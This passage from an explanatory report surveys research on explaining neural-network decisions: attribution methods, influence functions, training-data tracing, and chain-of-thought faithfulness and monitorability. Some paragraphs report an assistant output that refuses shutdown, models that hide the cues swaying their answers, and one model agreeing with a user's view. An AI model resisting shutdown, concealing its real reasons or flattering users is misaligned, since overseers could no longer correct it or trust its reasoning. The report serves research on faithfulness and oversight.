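Trained networks may not behave as badly as the theorem's worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten small networks on each of eight datasets, including one of credit approvals. They used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output depended on that input at all. Shapley values and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but not on images.

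### Narrower questions and direct tests

Bilodeau and colleagues' remedy is to choose a precise question and run the network many times to answer it. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the real effects of small changes to ten pixels, if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. An applicant who asks whether a debt of 1 would have changed her result needs only one run. Finding the smallest change that would reverse a refusal can be much harder, for the reasons Barceló and colleagues gave.

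Another option is to restrict the kind of model. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) calls an explanation informative if it rules out some of the functions the model might be. By this definition, a gradient is uninformative if the function is only known to be smooth, because the function's slope could be completely different a short distance away. If the lender could guarantee that the slope never changes by more than 2 per unit of debt, a slope of −4 at a debt of 2 would mean a slope between −4.2 and −3.8 at a debt of 2.1. Günther and colleagues derive conditions under which several explanation methods become informative.

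Some apparent failures of attribution methods come from confusing the inputs a model uses with the inputs that are related to the outcome. Suppose a model predicts whether people will repay a loan. One input is an income figure that contains a bookkeeping error, and another records the error. The model should subtract the error from the income figure. Gradients, LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients all assign importance to the recorded error, although it has no relation to repayment. *Explainable AI needs formalization* treats this as a flaw in these methods. It is a flaw if the user wants to know what predicts repayment, but the model does use that input.

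Researchers can also check attributions by changing the input and comparing the effect with the scores, but the result depends on how they change it. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested seven language models on four tasks by keeping the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, deleting the rest, and comparing this with keeping random tokens. In 18 of 56 cases, the chosen tokens preserved the prediction less often than random ones, and 14 of these cases used gradients. Half of the 18 were only slightly worse than random, with win rates between 45% and 50%.

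In a test of one Llama 3.2 model on a logic task, keeping the tokens that received the most attention and deleting the rest worked better than keeping random tokens 86% of the time. When Basu and Chakraborty replaced the other tokens with words from different examples instead of deleting them, the figure fell to 43%. Deleting most of a sentence leaves text unlike anything the model was trained on, so the deletion test may partly measure how the model reacts to broken text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore counts an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of changes the model was trained to handle.

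Attributions can also predict the size of an effect better than its direction. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) calculated approximate Shapley values for 116 internal features of a language model and then altered the features directly. With a linear classifier, the values had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the resulting effects and about zero with their direction.

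### Language models of different sizes

None of the recent experiments on language models isolates depth, width or training data. Basu and Chakraborty's models ranged from 1.5 to 8 billion parameters but came from several families, so differences between them could be due to training or design rather than size. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) tested two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, but its aim was to compare attribution methods. Its method, which also traces influence through the words a model has already written, performed better than direct attribution to the prompt at both sizes.

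*The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME* (Heyen, Widdicombe et al., 2024) compared four sizes of DeBERTaV3, a language model for tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Larger versions performed better, but LIME's explanations of their outputs didn't agree more closely with people's explanations. Heyen and colleagues suggest that LIME matches the model's internal process less well as size increases. The agreement scores alone don't show this, because a larger model could rely on different words than people do, and LIME could identify those words correctly. Basu and Chakraborty found almost no correlation between agreement with people and success in their deletion tests.

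*RSAT* (2026) trained models to cite the table cells behind their answers and found that larger models cited more faithfully. The faithfulness score rose from 0.85 to 0.98 between the smallest and largest Qwen models, and from 0.48 to 0.97 between the smallest and largest Llama models. But the models wrote these citations themselves, so the scores may mostly show that larger models are better at learning to cite.

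Larger models might also make removal tests harder to interpret. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) removed the sentences that seemed to support a statement in a biography, but models could still write plausible text from memory without them. A model that has memorised more should need the prompt less, although the experiment didn't test this across model sizes.

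Outsiders can't compute gradients for closed models, so they might study an open model instead. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works with eleven models, including open ones from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model yes-or-no questions about short passages, removed one sentence at a time, and recorded how the balance between "yes" and "no" shifted. For a typical pair of models, one model's answers accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, but the effects of removing sentences in one accounted for only 45% of the variation in those effects in the other. This second figure was only 56% even for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, which share a design.

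Part of the gap arises because two models can agree just by both being right. Among questions that both models answered correctly, the gap could reverse. Attention patterns were very similar across the open models, but they were almost useless for predicting which sentences affected the answer. A lender could therefore find an open model that makes nearly the same decisions as its closed one and still give applicants the wrong reasons. The test also needs the probabilities of the possible answers, which Chlenski and colleagues couldn't get for Claude or GPT-5.

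## Can an output be traced to the training data behind it?

Input attribution can trace a loan refusal only to details in the application. Tracing it to a past loan in the training data requires knowing how the applicant's score would have differed if the network had been trained without that loan. Retraining the network without each loan in turn would take far too long, so researchers estimate the difference.

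### The influence function

In 2017, Koh and Liang applied the influence function, a formula from classical statistics, to deep learning. The function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example were given slightly more or less weight.

Training looks for the weights θ that minimise J(θ), the average loss over n examples. If one example z gets extra weight ε, training minimises this instead:

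J(θ) + ε × L(z, θ)

L(z, θ) is the loss on z. At a minimum the gradient is zero, since otherwise a small change to the weights would lower the total further. The extra weight adds ε∇L(z) to the gradient, so the minimum moves by some amount Δ to a point where the gradient of J cancels it. For a small move, the gradient of J changes by HΔ, where H is the Hessian, a table of how fast the gradient for each weight changes as each other weight changes. Setting HΔ + ε∇L(z) to zero gives

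Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹∇L(z)

Deleting z is the same as setting ε to −1/n. Multiplying by the gradient of an output f then gives the change in that output:

change in f ≈ (1/n) × ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

When z is removed from the training data, the weights move in the direction of the training gradient ∇L(z). The inverse Hessian determines how far they move, given that the other examples still constrain them. The test gradient ∇f converts this movement into a change in the applicant's score.

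Suppose a lender predicts the same number of missed payments for everyone, and four past borrowers missed 2, 4, 6 and 8. If the loss is half the squared error, the best prediction is the average, 5, and the Hessian is 1. For the borrower who missed 8, the training gradient is 5 − 8 = −3, so the formula gives an estimated change of −3/4 if this borrower is deleted, which lowers the prediction to 4.25. The true answer is 4, the average of 2, 4 and 6. The estimate is off because deleting a quarter of the data isn't a small change. With 1,000 borrowers, the estimated change would be wrong by only 0.1%.

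The formula assumes that J has a single minimum, that training has reached it, and that the deletion barely moves it. Some simple models meet these conditions, but deep networks have many minima, and the seed helps determine which one a training run ends up near. Developers also usually stop training before it reaches any of them. The Hessian may have no inverse where they stop, so researchers add a small constant to its diagonal (damping). They also have to approximate the calculation, because the full Hessian of the largest Llama 3 model would have about 1.6 × 10²³ entries.

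### Shallow and deep networks

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared influence estimates with the results of retraining. The first tests used networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, trained on the Iris dataset (measurements of 150 flowers from three species). The main measure was the rank correlation, which is 1 if the estimates rank the training examples by importance in the same order as retraining does, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. It was 0.97 for a network trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 for the same network trained without it.

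Basu and colleagues then varied width and depth separately. Raising the width from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and increasing the depth to 8 layers also lowered it considerably. They partly blame the sharper curvature of the loss in deeper networks, which makes a straight-line estimate less accurate.

The next table shows the rank correlations for larger image classifiers, all trained with weight decay. Each correlation is for the test image on which the network had the highest loss.

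| Network | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network (2,600 parameters) | 0.87 | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

Estimates were fairly accurate for the shallowest networks and poor for the deepest. But these networks also differ in width and design, and each figure depends on one test picture and 40 training pictures. For a more typical digit, LeNet's correlation was only 0.29. On ImageNet, the correlations for two randomly chosen photographs were both below 0.15.

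### Was the retraining test at fault?

Some of these low correlations may come from noise in the retraining results, which serve as the right answers in this test. Basu and colleagues, who noticed this problem, trained their ImageNet network for two more passes without deleting anything, and the loss on one test photograph changed by 0.679. A change that large could easily hide the effect of deleting one photograph from 1.2 million.

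Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of width or depth. There may still be an effect, but the original study reported no statistical tests, so its trends on Iris could be due to chance. Epifano and colleagues did reproduce the sharp drop in larger networks. They suspect the retraining procedure caused it, because the loss on a test digit jumped around during retraining, as if the network had left the minimum it had settled in. They also criticise the rank correlation, which was about 0.85 both for estimates that matched the true changes well and for estimates that didn't.

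They also point out that more data makes the test harder, because deleting one example from a big enough dataset has almost no detectable effect. The deletion changes the example's weight by 1/n, which is about 0.0067 for Iris and 0.000017 for the 60,000 handwritten digits.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that the formula answers a different question from the retraining test. They found three main reasons for the mismatch:

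- Retraining from random weights can lead to a different minimum, while the formula describes a nudge to the finished network.
- Damping keeps the estimated weights close to where they were.
- Extra training changes an unfinished network whether or not anyone deletes an example.

Errors from the straight-line approximation and from approximating the inverse Hessian were at least ten times smaller for most of the networks.

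The formula instead estimates the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which describes how the finished network would change if someone adjusted it to fit one example less closely, while keeping its other predictions and its weights as close as possible to what they were. For AlexNet trained on handwritten digits, the influence estimates had a rank correlation of −0.08 with retraining from scratch, 0.58 with retraining from the finished weights, and 0.99 with the PBRF. For ResNet-20, the figures were −0.06, 0.09 and 0.76. These correlations come from only 20 deletions per network, but the difference is large. Bae and colleagues also found that wider networks had a smaller straight-line error, but found no strong effect of depth.

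This is a better defence of the formula than of its use for an applicant. A lender could still use the formula to find mislabelled loans in its records. But an applicant who asks whether she would have been approved if the lender had never recorded a certain loan is asking about a model retrained without that loan, which the PBRF doesn't measure.

### Removing many examples at once

Since a single example has so little effect, later work mostly predicts the effect of removing many. A datamodel is a simple function that predicts a network's loss on one test input from the list of examples in its training set. The usual version is a sum:

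predicted loss = sum of τᵢ over every example i in the training set

Each τᵢ is the fixed amount that example i adds to or subtracts from the loss. Researchers can find these numbers by training networks on many random subsets of the data and fitting the sum to the results. TRAK takes less computation. It estimates the numbers from gradients, after replacing the trained network with a linear approximation.

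The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well a method predicts a network's loss from the subset of data it was trained on. Researchers train new networks on random subsets, rank the subsets by actual loss and by predicted loss, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings. If the method ranks four subsets 1, 2, 3, 4 and their true order is 2, 1, 3, 4, the score is 0.8. Because only the order counts, a method can score 1 even if every effect it predicts is ten times too large.

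### Small models as stand-ins for large ones

These methods need less computation on a small network, so researchers often trace the data through a small model and assume that the results hold for a large one. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested this assumption in *Small-to-Large Generalization*. They trained language models with 40 to 760 million parameters on ten datasets, six from single sources such as Wikipedia and four built by automatic selection. They then checked whether the datasets that gave a small model a lower loss on a test also gave the largest model a lower loss.

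Models with 57 million parameters were mostly a good guide to the 760-million-parameter ones, despite being trained with 175 times less compute. The smallest models, trained with 370 times less, were still a good guide on four of the six tests, but a poor one on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which are both sets of factual questions. Small models could be useful guides even when their own answers were no better than guesses. The number of training tokens grew with the number of parameters, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

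Khaddaj and colleagues also calculated datamodels for ImageNet classifiers of different widths and tested how well each predicted the losses of the widest network. The widest network's own datamodel had an LDS of about 0.21. The score fell only to 0.19 for datamodels from networks up to 1,000 times smaller.

So a small network can replace a large one with little loss of accuracy, but the datamodels weren't accurate to begin with. This is partly because the estimation method makes similar approximations at every width, and partly because results vary between seeds. If the choice of subset caused only 10% of the variation in loss and the seed caused the rest, even a perfect datamodel would have a correlation of about √0.1, or 0.32, with the results of single training runs.

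The language-model experiment was also an easier test. Replacing Wikipedia with another source changes all of the training data, and averaging the loss over many test questions smooths out random differences. On individual questions, the small models tracked the large ones well for most of HellaSwag, a test of completing everyday descriptions, but less well for SQuAD. A small model can therefore teach a developer a lot about which dataset to choose, but these results tell an applicant very little about which past loans led to her refusal.

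### Differentiating through the whole training run

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) remove the seed's contribution by fixing the starting weights and the order of the data. They ask how one particular network would have turned out if some training examples had been missing. This suits the applicant's question, since her refusal came from one particular network.

Their method treats training as a long calculation in which each update depends on the weights the previous update left. It works backward through every update with the chain rule to find exactly how fast the final output changes as each training example is given more or less weight. This is the true influence function for that run. The method doesn't require a single minimum, a finished training run or an inverse Hessian. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that one such gradient can be used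 to predict the effect of removing any subset of the data, but only for one output, so each additional applicant requires another gradient.

The method requires smooth training, in which doubling a small change to an example's weight roughly doubles the effect of that change. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, so developers may have to modify them before training.

When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the training data, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 for a 9-layer CIFAR-10 classifier, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier method. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions, it scored 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. These results suggest that much of the earlier failure came from approximations and seed noise, and that a network with billions of parameters isn't inherently untraceable. But they traced only the fine-tuning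 data, not Gemma's pre-training data.

Tracing a model from the start of its training seems much harder. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) applied MAGIC to an 86-million-parameter model that learned arithmetic from a mixture of web text and exercises. As the calculation worked backward, the gradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, growth of 0.4% multiplies a number by about 10⁵³, and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can't store anything above about 3 × 10³⁸. Almost 45% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the growth produced usable numbers, but their LDS was only 0.22 with one seed and 0.17 with another, and neither was clearly better than chance.

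Tracing worked far better over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues traced four stretches of 100 steps each in a model with 152 million parameters, and the LDS was at least 0.86 in all four. Over a 400-step stretch in the smaller model, the score fell to −0.08, although the number of examples per step also changed. The length of the training run may limit tracing more than the number of parameters does, but the researchers didn't test the two separately.

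Even the accurate scores applied to only one run. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed or other training settings, the new ranking of the same blocks of text barely correlated with the old one (−0.01 to 0.09). The kinds of text that mattered were much more stable. In run after run, worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were heavily overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks.

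To check this on a larger scale, Lee and colleagues deleted whole categories of exercises and continued training. When they deleted the worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they deleted the same amount of random data. When they deleted the simple facts, it solved 126. The test problems had the same format as the worked examples, so deleting those examples may have removed practice with the format as well as with arithmetic. Still, tracing an ability to a category of data seems much more realistic than tracing it to individual documents.

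### Searching trillions of tokens

Tracing a large language model's output also requires searching an enormous training set. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied influence functions to models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. They approximated the inverse Hessian to make the calculation feasible, but they still needed a gradient for every training sequence they considered. Calculating these gradients for an entire training set takes about as much compute as pre-training the model, and a simple search would repeat the calculation for every output.

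They reduced the computation in two ways. One was to compress the gradients of dozens of outputs and compare each training sequence with all of them at once. The other was to consider only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the output, though this misses text related only in meaning. For most of the study, they scanned at least 10 million unfiltered sequences of 512 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens, which is about 0.03% of the data used to train the largest Llama 3 model.

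Influence was also spread across many sequences. On their scale, a sequence with an influence of 1 would multiply the probability of the model's answer by about 2.7. None of the eight outputs they plotted had a sequence that strong, and values above 0.1, which would raise the probability by about 11%, were rare. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of the 10 million sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the positive influence, depending on the output. That 1% is 100,000 sequences, far too many to serve as an explanation.

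In larger models, the most influential training sequences were also more abstractly related to the output. In one output, an assistant refused to be shut down and said that it would like to continue existing. For the 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential sequences mostly just shared phrases with this output, such as one about a political coalition with "no right to continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer asks its crew to stay, and another described a man close to death in a desert. Training text in one language also influenced outputs in other languages more strongly in larger models.

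These comparisons vary total parameter count, so they don't isolate depth or width. They also rely partly on people's interpretations of selected examples. Grosse and colleagues included only the feed-forward layers in their estimates. They checked those estimates against the PBRF rather than retraining, on small networks and the 810-million-parameter model. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites recent studies in which influence estimates for language models only weakly matched the effects of removing or reweighting the data.

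Repetition makes influence harder to detect in training data, as it does in a prompt. If 1,000 web pages state the same fact, deleting any one of them barely changes the model's output. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) finds that redundant and distracting text makes attribution less accurate. Scoring a document on its most relevant tokens gives better results than averaging over all of them.

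In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train the model to make its own output slightly more likely and, separately, slightly less likely, then measure which training texts it predicts better or worse. This avoids computing a separate gradient for each training text, but the model still has to process every text they want to score. The method outperformed earlier ones on measures of influence, but Berdoz and colleagues call finding the most influential training data a "fundamental open problem".

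### Matching text and finding causes

Searching for matching text is much easier. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the training data of the institute's open models for passages that match a model's output word for word. Lee and colleagues call this kind of search corroborative because it finds text that agrees with the output. They distinguish it from attribution that estimates what the model would have produced if it had not been trained on that text.

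A match shows that the words were in the training data, which is useful for checking a quotation or investigating copying. It doesn't show that the model would have answered differently without that passage, since it might have learned the same thing from others. A search for exact matches would also miss the scene with the ship's computer, which shares few words with the assistant's refusal. If larger models do draw on text that is more abstractly related to their outputs, matching words will find less of what influenced them.

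More flexible searches have a similar limitation. *DataDignity* (2026) tested methods for finding source documents on nine language models, scoring each method by the share of the right documents that appeared in its top ten results. Its best method averaged 77.2% on ordinary queries, compared with 55.7% for the best existing method, but its average fell to 44.4% on disguised queries. These scores measure how well a method finds a known source, not whether removing that source would change the answer. If a lender's search found a past borrower almost identical to the refused applicant, the lender would still have to retrain the network without that borrower's loan to learn whether the loan had affected the applicant's score.

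## Does a larger model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

A lender that uses a language model can also read its chain of thought, without computing gradients, tracing circuits or searching the training data. For example, a model might write that an applicant's debt is high for her income and then refuse her. Whether that reasoning explains the refusal depends on two easily confused properties: dependence, meaning that the answer would have been different if the written steps had been different, and disclosure, meaning that the steps mention whatever influenced the answer. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, call these causal and explanatory faithfulness.

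A model's reasoning can have either property without the other. Suppose the applicant's postcode leads the model to write that her debt is too high, and this sentence then leads it to refuse her. The refusal depends on the written reasoning, but the reasoning omits the postcode. If her debt had already determined the refusal before the model wrote anything, the same sentence would state the real cause, but the refusal wouldn't depend on the sentence.

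### Cutting and corrupting the steps

Researchers test whether a model's answer depends on its written steps by changing the steps and checking whether the answer changes too. Lanham, Chen and colleagues did this with a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, or put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.

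In one question, the model had to work out what share of a population own at least four televisions, given that 30% own a television and 24% of those own at least four. It multiplied the two numbers and chose 7.2%. Its answer depended on the 24% in its written reasoning. When the researchers changed that figure to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%.

The model's dependence on its written reasoning varied between tests. The full reasoning changed its answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three tests of school-level science. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots didn't improve accuracy over giving no reasoning, so the benefit doesn't come just from the extra computation. Rewording the reasoning also made little difference, which suggests that the model wasn't encoding hidden information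 in its choice of words.

Lanham and colleagues then compared models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters on a simpler measure: how often a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. Reasoning changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's on seven of the eight tests, and more often than any other size's on six. Models with fewer than 13 billion parameters gained little from reasoning, while the largest could often answer without it. Lanham and colleagues suggested that people who need faithful reasoning might do better with a less capable model.

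### Is the measure just accuracy?

*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) repeated the comparison with three families of open models. In Llama 2, answers depended less on the written reasoning as model size increased, as Lanham and colleagues had found. In a version of Pythia, this dependence rose until about 1 billion parameters and then fell, so the decline does not always start at 13 billion.

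They also noticed that a weak model may give the same answer twice just because it prefers a certain letter. To correct for this, they shuffled the answer options, measured how often the model still chose the same letter, and divided the original measure by that figure. The table shows how this correction changes the results for three imaginary models on a four-option test.

| Model | Same answer with and without reasoning | Same letter after shuffling | Ratio |
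|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses A | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Guesses at random | 25% | 25% | 1 |
| Always right | 100% | 25% | 4 |

A higher ratio is supposed to mean less faithful reasoning. After the correction, accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in the measure, compared with 2.5% before. Bentham and colleagues concluded that researchers shouldn't use it to measure faithfulness, since a model's reasoning doesn't become less faithful just because the model gets more questions right. But judging from the table, the correction appears to create part of this correlation. A model that can answer the questions correctly will choose the right option under its new letter, which lowers the figure in the third column and raises the ratio.

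The correction therefore doesn't refute the original observation that larger models more often reach the same answer without reasoning, but it casts doubt on whether this means their written reasoning fails to show how they reached it. A model that has learned to do a sum in one pass may still write out correct steps that match what it did.

Accuracy also complicates other tests of faithfulness. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) used a dataset in which people had labeled each piece of reasoning as faithful or unfaithful. In that dataset, 69% of the unfaithful reasoning came with a wrong answer. Checking only whether the answer was wrong identified unfaithful reasoning with an AUROC of 0.696, which matched or beat every purpose-built measure. Only a language model acting as a judge did better, at 0.782. If this holds elsewhere, larger models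 could appear more faithful only because they make fewer mistakes.

### Swapping letters between boxes

*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) avoids some of these problems with an artificial task in which every correct step is known. Four boxes hold the letters A to D, and the model follows a list of swaps, writing down the contents after each one. Suppose the boxes hold B, C, A, D and the last instruction is to swap boxes 1 and 4. The right answer is D, C, A, B. Xin replaces the contents written before this last swap with another possible arrangement, such as C, A, D, B. A model that relies on what is written then answers B, A, D, C, while one that has kept track of the letters internally can still give the right answer.

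The 25 models, including a compressed copy of one Qwen3 model, came from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families and had up to 14 billion parameters. Each received 1,800 problems with between 2 and 24 swaps. The smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters, followed the edit 16% of the time before post-training and 18% after it. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models followed it 97% of the time before post-training and 100% after it. For Gemma 3, the rate rose from 27% at 1 billion parameters to 98% at 12 billion.

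Xin concludes that larger models rely more on their written steps. But to count as following the edit, a model also has to carry out every remaining swap correctly, and small models often can't. The table shows what post-trained models did after the edit, except for the first column of percentages, which comes from separate runs without an edit.

| Model | Steps correct up to the edit point | Followed the edit | Returned to the true sequence | Other wrong answer or none |
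|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 23% | 18% | 3% | 79% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 93% | 85% | 1% | 13% |
| Qwen3 4B | 96% | 91% | 2% | 7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54% | 29% | 2% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 72% | 2% | 25% |

Even the smallest Qwen3 model rarely returned to the true sequence. Among its runs that either followed the edit or returned, about 86% followed the edit. Larger models therefore probably follow the edit more often mostly because they are better at swapping letters, rather than because they rely more on the text. The correlation of 0.99 between following the edit and getting the steps right fits this explanation.

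Xin tried to rule it out by counting only problems where the model's own steps had been correct up to the edit point. Larger models still followed the edit more often. But a model can get the early steps right and fail later. Qwen3 1.7B without post-training got the steps right up to the edit point 53% of the time, but correctly answered only 3% of the problems with 24 swaps.

The evidence about the larger models is more convincing because they could do the task almost perfectly when they wrote out the steps, yet they almost never corrected the edit. Post-training made little difference to this. Among Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters, those with and without it differed by at most 3 percentage points.

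### When a model needs the steps

This result is compatible with the one from Lanham and colleagues because the models needed written steps to do Xin's task, while a large model could answer correctly without them on many of the tests Lanham and colleagues used. When Xin told the models to give only the answer, the accuracy of every model that could do the task with steps fell to about chance, 1 in 24, on problems with four or more swaps.

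A likely reason is the model's limited depth. Each swap has to act on the result of the previous one, and a transformer has a fixed number of layers to do this in before it produces its next token. Writing down the contents of the boxes lets the model start again from the first layer with part of the work done. With only two swaps, post-trained Qwen3 models did improve with size when they answered directly, from 9% at 0.6 billion parameters to 58% at 14 billion. These models differ in both depth and width, so the experiment can't show which of the two helped. Xin expects still larger models to rely less on the written steps if they learn to do longer sequences internally.

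The kind of edit matters too. Xin discusses an experiment by Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) in which errors inserted into mathematical reasoning reduced larger models' accuracy much less. A wrong sum usually conflicts with numbers still in the question, so a capable model can recalculate it, whereas in the box task it would have to repeat every swap from the beginning. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that larger models relied more on earlier reasoning steps and less on the final ones, and gives both better reasoning and memorisation as possible explanations.

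Xin tested only one synthetic task and no models above 14 billion parameters, and switched off Qwen3's long reasoning mode. All the Qwen3 models were trained on 36 trillion tokens, so the amount of data doesn't explain the differences between them. Xin hoped to measure the effect of data with OLMo 2, which has copies saved during training, but none did the task well enough, and even the best got the steps up to the edit point right only 20% of the time.

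### Planting a cue

To test whether a model's reasoning discloses what influenced its answer, researchers change the question instead of the reasoning. They ask the question once normally and once with a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the cue influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the cue.

In one test of 12 open reasoning models, size was a poor guide to whether a model mentioned a cue that had changed its answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, planted six kinds of cue in 498 questions and gave them to models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Among cases where a cue changed the answer, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash mentioned it least often (39.7%) and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale most often (89.9%). Training method and model family predicted this rate better than parameter count did.

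Young also cites an earlier test by Chen and colleagues (2025), in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the cue only 39% of the time, although it is almost as large as DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Some of the differences between studies come from how researchers grade the reasoning. When Young applied three grading methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. By a keyword count, the models mentioned cues about 87.5% of the time in their reasoning but 28.6% of the time in their final answers, so a reader who sees only the final answer would miss most of these mentions.

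Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, compared three sizes within one family, Qwen3 models with 4, 30 and 235 billion parameters. A second language model, the monitor, read the reasoning and predicted what the answer would have been without the cue. Their score combines two rates:

score = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared)

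The monitor scored 35% for both the smallest and the largest model, so increasing the parameters roughly 60-fold brought no improvement. For comparison, a monitor that detected 12% of the influenced answers and cleared 97% of the others would score 34%.

Hase and Potts then trained the models to disclose cues. When a model's reasoning misled the monitor, they had the model rewrite it to mention the cue, then trained the model on the rewrite. This raised the score to 61% for the smallest model and 70% for the largest on kinds of cue not used in training. For example, a user asked OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b whether it was wrong to eat her husband's doughnut, and added that she thought it wasn't. Before training, the model answered no without mentioning her opinion as a reason. Afterwards, it still answered no, but wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

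Larger models may therefore learn disclosure more easily, even though they don't disclose more by default. But when the cue was evidence against an option instead of for it, training raised the largest Qwen3 model's score only from 53% to 57%.

### Tests that favour larger models

Disclosure does improve with size on other tests. Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models from 13 families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, by inserting a single word into a question. In one example, Qwen2.5 72B had to judge whether a passage implied that an older man was outdoors. The passage described him sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building. Adding "greyish" before "building" raised the model's probability of answering "yes" from 0.2% to 93.8%, but its explanation mentioned only the sweeping.

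A model could do well on a simple version of this test by repeating the whole question in every explanation, so Siegel and colleagues also counted how often explanations mentioned inserted words that had no effect. Larger models still did better on every measure, both within and across families. This may be partly because words that change a capable model's answer tend to change the meaning of the question, so a sensible explanation would mention them anyway. By contrast, a sensible explanation of a science question would not need to mention a professor's opinion.

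*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could propose a change to the input that would change their own answer, which is closer to what a refused applicant would want. Each doubling in model size roughly doubled the odds that the proposed change worked, which would raise a success rate of 20% to about 33%. But a model can do this well without any information about itself, because a change that alters the right answer will usually alter any competent model's answer.

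*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanations help other models predict how it will answer related questions. They did for every model tested, and the best explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Weak models gave less helpful explanations, but above a modest level of capability, helpfulness did not consistently rise or fall with size.

Models can also fail to disclose what influenced their answers when no cues have been planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unmentioned biases and illogical shortcuts in answers to ordinary questions. Models trained to reason at length generally did better than others but still had both problems.

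### Can anyone use what the reasoning discloses?

Reasoning is monitorable if someone who reads it can detect the behaviour they are looking for. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025) directly measures how well monitors do this. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that even good evidence that reasoning is faithful doesn't show that it is monitorable. They asked three language models to judge another model's analyses of security flaws in computer code. The judges saw the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and a reference answer, yet they graded only 42% of one model's analyses correctly, less than the 53% they would have achieved by labelling every analysis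 correct.

In one case, the model claimed that a hidden character in a piece of text would make a program write past the end of its memory. All three judges accepted the claim. A human expert rejected it because every function involved stops reading at that character. The mistake was visible in the written reasoning, but finding it required knowing how the functions worked.

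## What do these limits mean for explaining high-stakes decisions?

A lender, hospital or public office that uses a neural network may have a legal duty to explain its decisions. Some laws require a reason for each individual decision, others require a description of the system, and others require a person who can intervene. Using a large network can make one of these requirements very hard to meet while having little effect on the others.

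### Data protection law in the EU

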